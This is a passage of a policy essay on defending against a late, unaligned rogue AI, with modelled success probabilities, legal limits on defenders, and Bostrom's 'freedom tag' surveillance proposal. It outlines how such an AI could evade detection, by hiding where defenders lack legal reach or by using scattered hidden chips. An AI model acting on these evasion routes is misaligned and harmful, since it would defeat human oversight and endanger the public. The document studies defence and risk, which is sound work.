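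Kokotajlo prefers armour where it is possible but thinks it often isn't. Society deals with murder mostly by catching murderers, because giving everyone body armour would be impractical. He would decide case by case. He thinks the most important protection is for the most powerful AIs to be aligned, as they are in this scenario, and that the world might cope with less powerful AIs that aren't aligned.

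The murder comparison is weaker when the crime is a global catastrophe. Police usually catch murderers after they have killed someone, and the prospect of prison deters many would-be killers. Neither helps against an attacker that needs to succeed only once and doesn't fear punishment. The defenders would have to catch the latecomer while it was still preparing.

The law limits defenders most when they try to stop the rogue AI itself. Barten and Martin point out that a private security company may have few powers beyond its clients' computers, and that an operation on another country's territory could count as an act of war. Suppose defenders stop a latecomer after two months on average, which leaves it a 17 per cent chance of success. If one time in five it hides somewhere they can't legally reach, and nobody else stops it, that chance doubles to 33 per cent. Air filters and programs without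 memory errors still work when defenders have no legal power to reach the AI.

Bostrom's solution is much stronger preventive policing. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, he imagines everyone wearing a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that an AI monitors for signs of forbidden activity. Human officers review anything suspicious. He calculates that if this cost $140 per person a year, monitoring everyone would cost less than 1 per cent of world economic output.

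Expense is the least serious drawback of such a system. Bostrom acknowledges that it could help a despotic government crush all opposition and stay in power indefinitely, and he presents it as something a vulnerable world might need, not as a policy to adopt now. It would also flag innocent people. Even if it wrongly flagged only one person in a million each day, officers would have 8,000 innocent people to investigate daily in a world of 8 billion.

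Cameras that watch people are also poorly suited to finding a rogue AI on hidden servers. They might catch a human accomplice in a laboratory, but they wouldn't catch an AI looking for a flaw in software or cryptography. Monitoring suspicious DNA orders and large collections of chips would be more relevant and would intrude on far fewer people's lives, though a late rogue AI with a few thousand scattered chips might escape notice.

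In the model, if a general defence blocks half of the vulnerabilities that are still open, the latecomer needs 20 months instead of ten to find one, and its chance of doing so before it is stopped falls from 17 to 9 per cent. Halving the time it takes to stop the latecomer reduces that chance by the same amount, and doing both reduces it to 5 per cent. Which approach is cheaper depends on the danger. Clean air recovers part of its cost by preventing ordinary illness, but nobody knows of adequate protection against mirror bacteria, so defenders have to rely on withholding the components and catching anyone who tries to make them.
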